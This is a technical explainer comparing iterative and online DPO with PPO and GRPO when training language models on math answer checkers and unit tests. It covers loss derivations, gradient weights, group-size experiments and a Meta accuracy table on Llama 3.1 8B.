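# Iterative and online DPO compared with PPO and GRPO when both train on the same answer checker or unit tests

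## What a checker rewards and how the two kinds of training use it

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are methods for improving a large language model after its initial training on text. Developers apply all three to mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an attempt at a problem is right. DPO uses the results to pair a right attempt with a wrong one at the same problem, then makes the right attempt more probable relative to the wrong one. PPO and GRPO, which are policy-gradient reinforcement learning methods, treat each result as a numerical reward and adjust the model to raise its average reward. DPO originally used a fixed set of pairs. Iterative and online DPO draw new attempts from the model as it changes, much as PPO and GRPO do, so they are alternatives to PPO and GRPO for the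 same tasks.

### The policy, the response and the checker

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy and write $\pi(y|x)$. Training moves probability from some responses to others.

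A checker, or verifier, is a program that marks a response right or wrong. The verifiable reward is the number it returns, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In mathematics, the prompt specifies a fixed place for the final answer, and the checker compares only that answer with a reference answer. Nobody has to grade the reasoning, but a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

A checker can't just compare characters, because 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, therefore scored responses with Math-Verify, an open-source tool from Hugging Face. It finds the answer in the response, converts it to a symbolic expression and tests whether the expression equals the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how an older checker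 failed at each step. It missed answers that did not come after a set sentence, could not convert intervals or percentages, and counted 0.333333 as different from 1/3. When Hugging Face rescored 3,751 models with Math-Verify on 1,324 hard problems, the average score rose by 4.66 points, though the models had not changed.

For code, the checker runs the model's program against unit tests. Each test supplies an input and compares the program's output with the expected output. The program usually receives a reward only if it passes every test.

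Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, found that answer matchers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured three widely used answer matchers, including Math-Verify. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and more when a stronger model had written the responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a collection of programming problems, accept 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejects, although inspection found only about half of those to be wrong.

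A checker's settings also affect what it rewards. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and ran them through several checkers. Two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewritten answers, and 93% of the default configuration's failures were caused by whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. These figures are not error rates for training, because models do not produce such variants at the rate Xin did. Still, two experiments can both use Math-Verify and reward different answers. Within a single experiment, checker errors affect DPO and GRPO more evenly. A correct answer that the checker rejects can become the rejected response in a DPO pair or receive a zero reward in a GRPO group, and either method then makes that answer less likely.

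### The DPO loop

The plainest way to train on verdicts is to keep the responses that the checker accepts and fine-tune the model on those. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RAFT, and it throws the wrong responses away. DPO puts them to use. With a checker, its loop runs like this:

1. Draw $n$ responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Run the checker on every response.
3. Pick a right response as the chosen one, $y_c$, and a wrong one as the rejected one, $y_r$. This requires a mixed group, meaning at least one right and one wrong response among the $n$. If there is none, skip the prompt.
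4. Update the policy with the DPO loss on these pairs.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from the start of training or from some later point. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability, measured against the reference model, than the rejected one does. Nothing in it requires the chosen response to become more probable outright.

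Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived this loss from a standard aim in reinforcement learning for language models, which is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. The divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. The best policy for that aim multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

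The derivation then uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers one response to another as $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt-only term cancels in this difference, so the probability depends only on the policy and the reference model. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Minimising the loss fits the policy to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

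Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for human preferences, which are noisy. A checker's verdicts fit the Bradley–Terry model less well. Under this model, a response with reward 1 should beat one with reward 0 with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, but in checked pairs the correct response always wins. Fitting such data perfectly would require an unlimited gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, so DPO on checked pairs does not exactly solve the problem from which its loss was derived. Lanchantin and colleagues also note that DPO has no theoretical guarantee on how much lowering the loss raises the expected reward. Its effect on accuracy therefore has to be measured experimentally.

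### The PPO and GRPO loop

PPO begins the same way, with responses from the policy and verdicts from the checker, but it forms no pairs. It makes each token of a response more or less probable according to the token's advantage $A_t$, which is positive if things went better than a baseline and negative if they went worse. The baseline comes from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. PPO maximises

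$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the responses, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $h_t$ is the prompt plus the part of the response before that token. The ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and changes as the trainer makes several updates on the same batch. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage adds nothing more to the objective once its probability has risen to 1.2 times the old value, and a token with a negative advantage adds nothing more once its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value.

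The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive in memory, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to do without it. GRPO draws a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage:

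$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

These advantages go into the same clipped expression as in PPO. GRPO averages it over the tokens of each response and over the group, then subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. In a group with both right and wrong responses, the right ones get positive advantages and the wrong ones get negative advantages. If the responses are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the gradient for that prompt. DPO skips the same prompts because it can't pair a right response with a wrong one.

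The name GRPO covers several variants. Lanchantin and colleagues subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. They also don't divide by response length, which they found less stable. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, keep both divisions and score responses as 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. This scoring doesn't change the advantage, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

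### From offline to online

How often the policy supplies new responses is a separate choice from the loss. Large training systems usually keep two copies of the model, one to generate responses and one that the optimiser updates. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the whole range of refresh schedules with one number, $s$, which counts the updates between refreshes of the generating copy.

In offline DPO, $s$ is infinite because the starting model writes all the responses before training begins. Iterative DPO works in rounds, each often one pass through the training problems, and draws new responses from the latest model before every round, so $s$ is large but finite. Semi-online DPO refreshes the generating copy on a fixed schedule with $s$ greater than 1, usually far more often than once a round. Lanchantin and colleagues used values of 100 and 10 in their mathematics experiments. At $s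 = 1$ the training is online, and each response comes from the current version of the policy, which is what on-policy means. With a larger $s$, the policy lag, which is the number of updates between the version that wrote a response and the version learning from it, runs from 0 just after a refresh to $s - 1$ just before the next.

A larger $s$ lets the generating machines write all the responses for an interval in parallel, without waiting for the optimiser. The DPO loss can be computed on pairs from any source, so any value of $s$ is at least permissible. PPO and GRPO estimate the gradient of the current policy's reward, so they need fresh responses, and the ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for small lags. *DeepSeekMath* made one update after each round of sampling, so $\rho_t$ was 1 and clipping had no effect.

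### Origins in 2024

Both lines of work date from early 2024, and their models and scores are now outdated. *DeepSeekMath* came first, in February. It used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 responses to each, and raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO's first rewards came from a learned reward model trained on rule-based verdicts. DeepSeek later used a checker instead to train its reasoning models.

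In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (April 2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues applied iterative DPO to checked answers. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on the roughly 7,500 grade-school word problems in GSM8K's training set. In each of four rounds, they drew 30 solutions per problem, checked whether each final answer exactly matched the known one, and formed 10 pairs per problem. A human-written solution could serve as the winner if the model had found none. Each round trained on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs for at most 5,000 updates, with the previous round's model as the reference. They also added a negative log-likelihood term to the DPO loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response. Accuracy on the GSM8K test problems rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%.

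Two side experiments by Pang and colleagues bear on later work. In one, they removed the added term. The first round then reached only 61.8%, and the chosen responses became less probable during training, which the DPO loss allows. In the other, they doubled the number of pairs in the first round and reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round on new responses. They concluded that updating the model between rounds helps in a way that more pairs from the old model do not. But the second round also reset the reference model, so the gain can't be attributed to the new responses alone.

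### What "the same reward" leaves open

When an experiment trains DPO and GRPO on the same verifiable reward, only the rule that scores a response to a prompt as 0 or 1 has to be the same. The prompts can still differ, and their difficulty affects how many groups contain both correct and incorrect responses. The number of responses per prompt can also differ, and the methods use those responses differently, since standard DPO trains on two from a group while GRPO trains on all of them. The limit on response length affects the reward too, because a response that reaches the limit before stating an answer normally scores 0, however good its reasoning was up to that point.

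Optimiser settings are hard to equalise across methods. Lanchantin and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, and on mathematics they updated the reference model during online DPO but not during GRPO. Using the same $\beta$ would not have been fairer, because $\beta$ scales the gap inside the logistic function in DPO but weights a separate penalty in GRPO. The software can also differ. Xiong and colleagues ran GRPO and PPO in one framework but took their iterative DPO baseline from another project's code.

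How to measure compute is another choice. Runs with the same number of updates may generate very different numbers of responses, and even runs that generate the same number of responses may need different amounts of memory and time. A claim that one method uses less compute means little unless it specifies which of these it compares.

### The tests and their noise

Studies of these methods on mathematics mostly report accuracy on a few public tests. MATH-500 has 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and Minerva Math and OlympiadBench have hundreds each. AMC23 and AIME24, which come from American competitions, have 40 and 30 problems respectively. Lanchantin and colleagues also set aside 1,980 test problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of school and competition problems, and trained on the rest.

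The two popular competition sets are so small that one more right answer adds 2.5 points on AMC23 and 3.3 points on AIME24. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model gets different problems right on different runs. If a model has a 30% chance on every problem, the standard deviation of its score on a single run is about 8 points with 30 problems and 2 points with 500. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on AIME24 and AMC23. The standard errors that Lanchantin and colleagues computed over 50 random seeds follow the same pattern, at 4 to 7 points on AMC23, 1 to 2 on MATH-500 and about half a point on their NuminaMath test.

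The usual remedy is to average over many evaluation runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for the small tests. Xiong and colleagues averaged 16 responses per problem and left out AIME24 because its trend was very noisy for every method they tried. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in a single evaluation, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics and may happen to suit one method. Averaging also doesn't account for variation in training, since a second training run with the same settings can end at a different accuracy. An experiment with one training run per method gives no estimate of that difference.

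## How DPO and GRPO turn the same verdicts into an update

For a single prompt, DPO and GRPO both move the model towards correct responses and away from incorrect ones. They differ in how many responses they compare and how much weight they give the comparison. Their gradients show both differences when written in terms of $g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest.

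### The two gradients

The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios of policy to reference. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $m$. A step that lowers the loss therefore follows

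$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(g(y_c) - g(y_r)\big)$$

When the policy equals its reference, $m = 0$ and $\sigma(-m) = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference between the two gradients then has weight 0.05.

GRPO's gradient is just as short if each batch of fresh responses is used for only one update and the loss has no KL term or division by response length. The ratio $\rho_t$ is then 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient of each token's term is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. Summing over tokens gives $A_i\, g(y_i)$ for response $i$, and the update is the average of this over the group.

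Let $p$ be the share of right responses in the group. The mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so every right response has advantage $A_+ = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and every wrong one has $A_- = -\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. Write $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ for the average gradients of the right and the wrong responses. Then

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\, g(y_i) = p\,A_+\,\bar g_+ + (1-p)\,A_-\,\bar g_- = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

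*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that this holds exactly for a mixed group of any size. The weight of the update therefore equals the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Without the division, as in the variant that Lanchantin and colleagues used, the weight is $p(1-p)$.

Both methods therefore follow a right-minus-wrong difference. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO and DPO are equivalent "up to positive weighting". Their updates can still point in different directions, because a training batch adds up differences from many prompts. These differences can conflict, so changing their relative weights changes the direction of the whole step.

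### Eight responses, two of them right

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem and the checker accepts two. The fraction accepted is $p = 0.25$, and the standard deviation of the 0/1 rewards is 0.43. GRPO gives each right response an advantage of $0.75/0.43 = +1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.25/0.43 = -0.58$. After averaging over the eight responses, the update weights the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong responses by 0.43.

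The same responses can form $2 \times 6 = 12$ pairs for DPO. DPO usually trains on one pair chosen at random, but it can also average the loss over all 12. The table compares the options, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy still equal to its reference.

| Update | Coefficient on each right response | Coefficient on each wrong response | Weight of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random DPO pair | 0.05 on one, 0 on the other | −0.05 on one, 0 on the other five | 0.05 |
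| All 12 DPO pairs, averaged | 0.025 | −0.008 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 0.217 | −0.072 | 0.43 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.094 | −0.031 | 0.19 |

The last three rows describe steps in exactly the same direction. The random pair gives that direction on average, but with more noise. If the gradients of individual responses vary independently and equally, the difference between the gradients of one right and one wrong response has three times the variance of the difference between the average gradient of two responses and that of six. This may matter little in practice, since Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial change when they trained on all pairs.

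The overall size of the weights matters less than it appears to in the table, because developers choose a learning rate for each method and Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. The relative weights between prompts do matter. GRPO's weight would have been 0.50 if four of the eight responses had been right, and 0.33 if one had been. Without the division by the standard deviation, those weights would be 0.25 and 0.11. DPO at zero margin gives both prompts 0.05, because the loss for a pair doesn't depend on how many other responses were right.

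### When there are only two responses

With two responses, one right and one wrong, GRPO's advantages are $+1$ and $-1$, and its update is $\tfrac12\big(g(y_c) - g(y_r)\big)$. DPO's update, when the policy equals its reference, is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(g(y_c) - g(y_r)\big)$. The two differ only by the factor $\beta$, which is the same for every prompt, so a batch of such pairs moves the model in the same direction under either method.

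That shared direction is, on average, the gradient of accuracy. Let $q$ be the policy's chance of answering the prompt correctly, which is also its expected reward. The gradient of $q$ is $q$ times the expected $g(y)$ over right responses. Probabilities must sum to one, so $g(y)$ averages to zero over all responses, which lets the gradient be rewritten as a difference:

$$\nabla_\theta q = q(1-q)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{right}] - \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{wrong}]\big)$$

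Two random responses get different verdicts with probability $2q(1-q)$, and GRPO gives each such pair weight ½. Its expected update is therefore $\nabla_\theta q$, and DPO's is $\beta\,\nabla_\theta q$. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for GRPO by showing that the expected advantage with two responses is the reward minus $q$, not divided by the standard deviation.

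Larger groups change GRPO's objective slightly. As the group grows, the expected weight approaches $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and GRPO follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$ instead of $q$. This function is steepest near 0 and 1. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, a small gain in accuracy raises the objective by about 4.6 times the gain on a problem the model solves 5% of the time, compared with 2 times on a problem it solves half the time. Comparing group sizes therefore also means comparing slightly different objectives, unless the experimenter removes the division by the standard deviation.

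### Where the updates part

The agreement holds only while the policy equals its reference. As training proceeds, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ comes to differ between pairs. Suppose the log-ratio of policy to reference probability is 20 nats higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one (a nat is a difference of 1 in natural logarithms). With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 2, and $\sigma(-2)$ is 0.12, so the pair has less than a quarter of its original weight. If the log-ratio is instead 20 nats higher for the rejected response, the factor rises to 0.88. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round relative to the reference.

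Long responses reach such gaps easily, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If both responses have 1,000 tokens, raising one's log-probability by 0.01 nats per token and lowering the other's by the same amount produces a 20-nat gap. This changes each token's probability by only about 1%. With 100 tokens each, the change would have to be about 10%. With the same $\beta$, the weight therefore fades after a much smaller change per token in long solutions.

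PPO and GRPO limit how far the policy changes token by token. The 1% shifts above are far inside a 20% clipping limit, so clipping would not weaken the update. The ratio $\rho_t$ also resets with each batch because it measures change since the responses were drawn, whereas DPO measures change since the reference model was last set, which may be thousands of updates ago. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns every margin to zero and restores the full weight.

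GRPO's weight can also shrink, but it depends on the share of a prompt's responses that are right, and falls when nearly all or nearly none are. When half are right, the weight is 0.5 however far the policy has moved from its reference. A KL penalty would pull the policy back toward the reference, but it is a separate term and doesn't change the weight.

The objectives differ in the policies they lead to as well as in how fast they get there. DPO's loss defines a target margin for each pair of responses. With noisy preferences, this target is finite. For example, at the 73% win rate that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1, the target is $m = 1$, a gap of 10 nats when $\beta = 0.1$. Checked pairs have no finite target, so DPO keeps widening the gap, with a weight that shrinks but never reaches zero. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that even for noisy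 preferences among a fixed set of responses, DPO's optimal policy generally has no closed form and is defined only implicitly, by a condition involving the reference model and the sampling distribution.

Policy gradient methods optimize expected reward, or a function of it in GRPO's case, and have no target for any particular pair of responses. Each response matters only through its contribution to expected reward. DPO's loss is not tied to expected reward in this way. The two responses in a pair hold a tiny share of the policy's probability. The loss can fall even as both become less likely and the probability they lose goes to other responses, which may be wrong. Drawing new responses partly fixes this, because wrong answers that have become common are then likely to appear as rejected responses in later pairs.

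The methods also differ in whether they divide by response length, a step the simplified derivation left out. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a 100-token response gets ten times the weight of a token with the same advantage in a 1,000-token response. Standard DPO sums over the tokens instead.

### Groups without a contrast

If the policy solves a problem with probability $q$, the chance that $n$ responses include both a right and a wrong one is $1 - q^n - (1-q)^n$. For a hard problem with $q = 0.05$, this is 9.5% with two responses and 34% with eight. For a problem with $q = 0.5$, it is 50% with two and 99% with eight.

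In all other groups, the responses either all pass or all fail, which gives DPO and GRPO no learning signal. Eight wrong solutions may contain different mistakes, but if the checker gives them all 0, its scores don't show which is closest to being right. PPO can still learn from such a group because its baseline comes from the value model. If the value model predicted a 30% chance of success, a wrong response scores below the baseline even when all the other responses are wrong. Whether this helps is an empirical question. Xiong and colleagues found that discarding all-wrong groups improved a policy gradient method that would otherwise have trained on them.

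The formula explains why DPO benefits from drawing more responses than it trains on. With eight draws, it finds a pair for the hard problem about 3.5 times as often as with two. The chance of finding a pair also affects how much training each problem gets. With eight responses per prompt and all margins at zero, a problem with $q = 0.05$ receives on average 34% of the DPO weight of a problem with $q = 0.5$. The figure is 25% for GRPO, or 19% if GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. DPO thus puts relatively more weight on hard problems at the start, provided that the sampler can find a right answer.

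Bay and Yearick estimated how many groups are wasted on Big-Math, which contains 215,608 problems with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each. By the formula, 59% of groups would be unanimous with four responses, 44% with eight and 17% with 64. Drawing eight responses directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. These figures are for a fixed model, and the share changes as training makes hard problems easy.

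DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples more prompts until the batch has enough mixed groups. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this raised accuracy on the hardest problems fastest but required 3.5 times as many samples. Their simulated policy had one parameter per prompt, so it could not show how learning on one problem affects another. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and found that the extra sampling added over 25% to the time per step and lowered final accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle.

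### GRPO with two responses

In *It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO*, Wu and colleagues reasoned that if GRPO works by contrasting right and wrong responses, as DPO does, it shouldn't need a large group to estimate a baseline. So they ran GRPO with two responses per prompt and compared it against GRPO with 16.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH and on 7,500 questions from DAPO-Math-17k. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but only on MATH. Every run made ten passes through its questions. Each batch held 512 responses, either two for each of 256 prompts or 16 for each of 32 prompts. The two-response runs therefore made about one-eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate for those runs eightfold to compensate.

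The two-response runs generated 150,000 responses each, compared with 1.2 million for the 16-response runs, and took 21% of the training time. Wu and colleagues report that the two-response runs reached 98.1% of the average performance of the 16-response runs. Plain accuracy, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, five test sets and five training runs, was 38.3% with two responses and 39.4% with 16. The untrained models averaged 22.4%, so training with two responses preserved about 94% of the accuracy gain from training with 16.

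The accuracy loss was small but not random. Training with sixteen responses scored higher than training with two in 19 of the 25 comparisons, including all 15 that involved a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH did slightly better with two. Each condition had only one training run, so the difference for any single model could be chance. The time saving is much larger than this uncertainty, and losing one point of accuracy is a modest drawback for a developer who can only do a short run.

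The equal number of passes makes it hard to attribute the result to group size alone, because the two-response runs also had fewer total responses, fewer updates and a higher learning rate. Wu and colleagues argue that with the same total number of responses, small groups would be no worse at finding correct answers to hard problems. Eight pairs contain as many attempts as one group of 16, and the later pairs come from a policy that may have improved. In a longer run that replaced unanimous pairs with new samples, the two-response version overtook the 16-response version in less time.

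None of the runs used the DPO loss. They show that a policy gradient can learn from isolated pairs, which makes it less likely that training on two responses at a time hurts DPO much. They did not test the effect of fading weights or the choice of reference model. DPO can also get more from a pair than these runs suggest, because iterative DPO usually draws many responses and picks two with different verdicts, whereas two-response GRPO has to use the two it draws.

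### How large a group GRPO needs

In other experiments, very small groups reduced accuracy more. In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) trained five combinations of model and dataset with two, four and eight responses per prompt. Going from eight responses to two lowered accuracy in all five, by 1.4 to 5.6 points. Qwen3-1.7B fell from 84.5% to 78.9% on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 75.8% to 72.2% on MATH-500. Groups of two took between a quarter and a third as long as groups of eight.

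Kim attributes the lost accuracy to noise in the group mean, which can give a response an advantage of the wrong sign. This can happen with Kim's GSM8K rewards, which were 2 for an exact match and 1.5 for an equivalent number in another form. In a group of two, a response that scores 1.5 is below the mean if the other scores 2 and above it if the other scores 0. With rewards of 0 and 1, the sign can't be wrong, because in any group with both right and wrong responses, the right ones score above the mean and the wrong ones below it. Kim also lists a single learning rate for all group sizes, whereas Wu and colleagues raised theirs for small groups, so some of the lost accuracy may come from too little training. One table caption in Kim's paper still describes its numbers as placeholders, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

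In several smaller tests, the useful minimum was around four or five responses per prompt. Lian found that four responses beat two on Countdown and that eight added little. Two responses did especially badly in DAPO without a KL penalty, where the policy drifted far from its starting point and its gradients grew large. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, groups of three scored 0.9 points below groups of five because so many of them received the same verdict on every response. Groups of eight added 0.1 points but used 46% more compute. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), a model that learned to locate items on a screen averaged 63.4%, 63.3% and 63.5% with groups of four, eight and 32. Lanchantin and colleagues also found no gain beyond eight.

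Average accuracy can hide a benefit of larger groups. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a related method with groups of four and 16 for the same number of updates. The larger groups raised accuracy on a single attempt by only 0.37 points, but they raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by 1.93 points. A larger group is more likely to include a rare right answer to a hard problem, which training can then make more common. The groups of 16 also used four times as many responses per update, so the test doesn't show that larger groups were the best use of the extra samples.

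Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, addressed that question with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They measured compute as the total number of responses, which is problems per batch times group size times number of updates, and looked for the best way to divide each budget among the three. Models trained with small groups improved quickly and then levelled off, so small groups did best at low budgets. Models trained with larger groups improved for longer and did best at high budgets. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and problems it initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best group size rose to 512, and larger groups, up to 2,048, did no better.

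This fits Wu and colleagues' result if their runs were at the low-compute end of the range, but Cheng and colleagues tested no group smaller than eight. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that problems compete with one another during training. With small groups, the model improved sharply on some problems and ended near zero on others, even some it had solved fairly often at the start. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly.

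Smaller groups worked better on harder problems, the opposite of what the usable-prompt formula implies. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with a 5% solve rate needs 69 responses before its expected update reaches 95% of the large-group value, compared with 11 for a problem with a 50% solve rate. But this calculation doesn't account for other uses of those responses. Cheng and colleagues found that on problems the model almost never solves, most samples in very large groups produced no signal. More frequent updates on the few problems the model could sometimes solve raised average accuracy further, though larger groups helped the model solve more problems at least once.

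*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical analysis of gradient noise, also finds a best group size between the extremes. When the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups leave fewer prompts and so increase the noise from the choice of problems, while smaller groups make the baseline noisier. The best size depends on the ratio of these two sources of noise, which varies with the model and the data. Wu and colleagues argue that noise depends on the total number of responses in a batch, so a developer can halve the group and double the number of prompts without adding noise. Their argument treats responses as independent, whereas the 2026 analysis accounts for the dependence created by the baseline that responses in a group share.

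Estimates of the best group size are well above two. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tested groups of 4 to 128 at a fixed sampling budget. In its first experiment, groups of 32 gave the best accuracy at all but one point in training. On MATH, groups of 64 usually did best. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared the gradient from a batch with a more precise estimate from a much larger set of responses. With 4,096 responses in the batch, groups of 16 came within 0.015 of the best cosine similarity for GRPO. For PPO, group size hardly mattered or small groups did best, as expected, because PPO takes its baseline from a value model.

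## Meta's experiment with different sampling frequencies on Llama 3.1 8B

For a single prompt, DPO and GRPO move the policy in nearly the same direction while it still matches its reference model. How much they differ after thousands of updates, and how old the responses can get before DPO performs worse, can't be derived algebraically. Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, tested both in an experiment released in June 2025. They kept the model, problems and checker the same, and varied the loss and the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that generates responses.

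### The set-up

Lanchantin and colleagues started with the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used problems from NuminaMath. They removed proofs, which an answer matcher can't score, and multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick an option without useful reasoning. They also removed synthetic problems because their reference answers might be wrong. This left 261,440 problems, from which they set aside 1,980 each for validation and testing. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by a final answer in a fixed sentence. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and Math-Verify scored them 1 or 0.

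Each update used 64 prompts. For DPO, the trainer formed each pair by randomly choosing one correct and one incorrect response to the same prompt. Roughly half of the NuminaMath prompts in a batch went unused because their responses were all correct or all incorrect. GRPO used eight responses per prompt in the main comparison. The published settings don't give the number for DPO, so the results can't show which method needed fewer generated responses.

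The DPO runs used $s = 1$, 10, 100 and infinity (fully offline training). One pass through the training problems takes about 4,000 updates, so $s = 100$ means about 40 refreshes per pass. Iterative DPO usually waits much longer between refreshes; Pang and colleagues, for example, allowed up to 5,000 updates. Meta's experiment did not test schedules like this, which fall between $s = 100$ and fully offline training.

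Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only at $s = 1$. PPO corrects for older responses with the ratio $\rho_t$, and the proof behind this correction assumes that each advantage belongs to a single token. GRPO gives one advantage to the whole response, so they could not rely on the same proof. They left GRPO with policy lag to later work, such as *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026), which made 1,024 updates per round of sampling. The experiment therefore measures how lag affects DPO, but not whether it affects DPO less than GRPO.

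### Accuracy at each sampling interval

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 solutions per problem, with the reported standard error in brackets.

| Training | $s$ | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | ∞ | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
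| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

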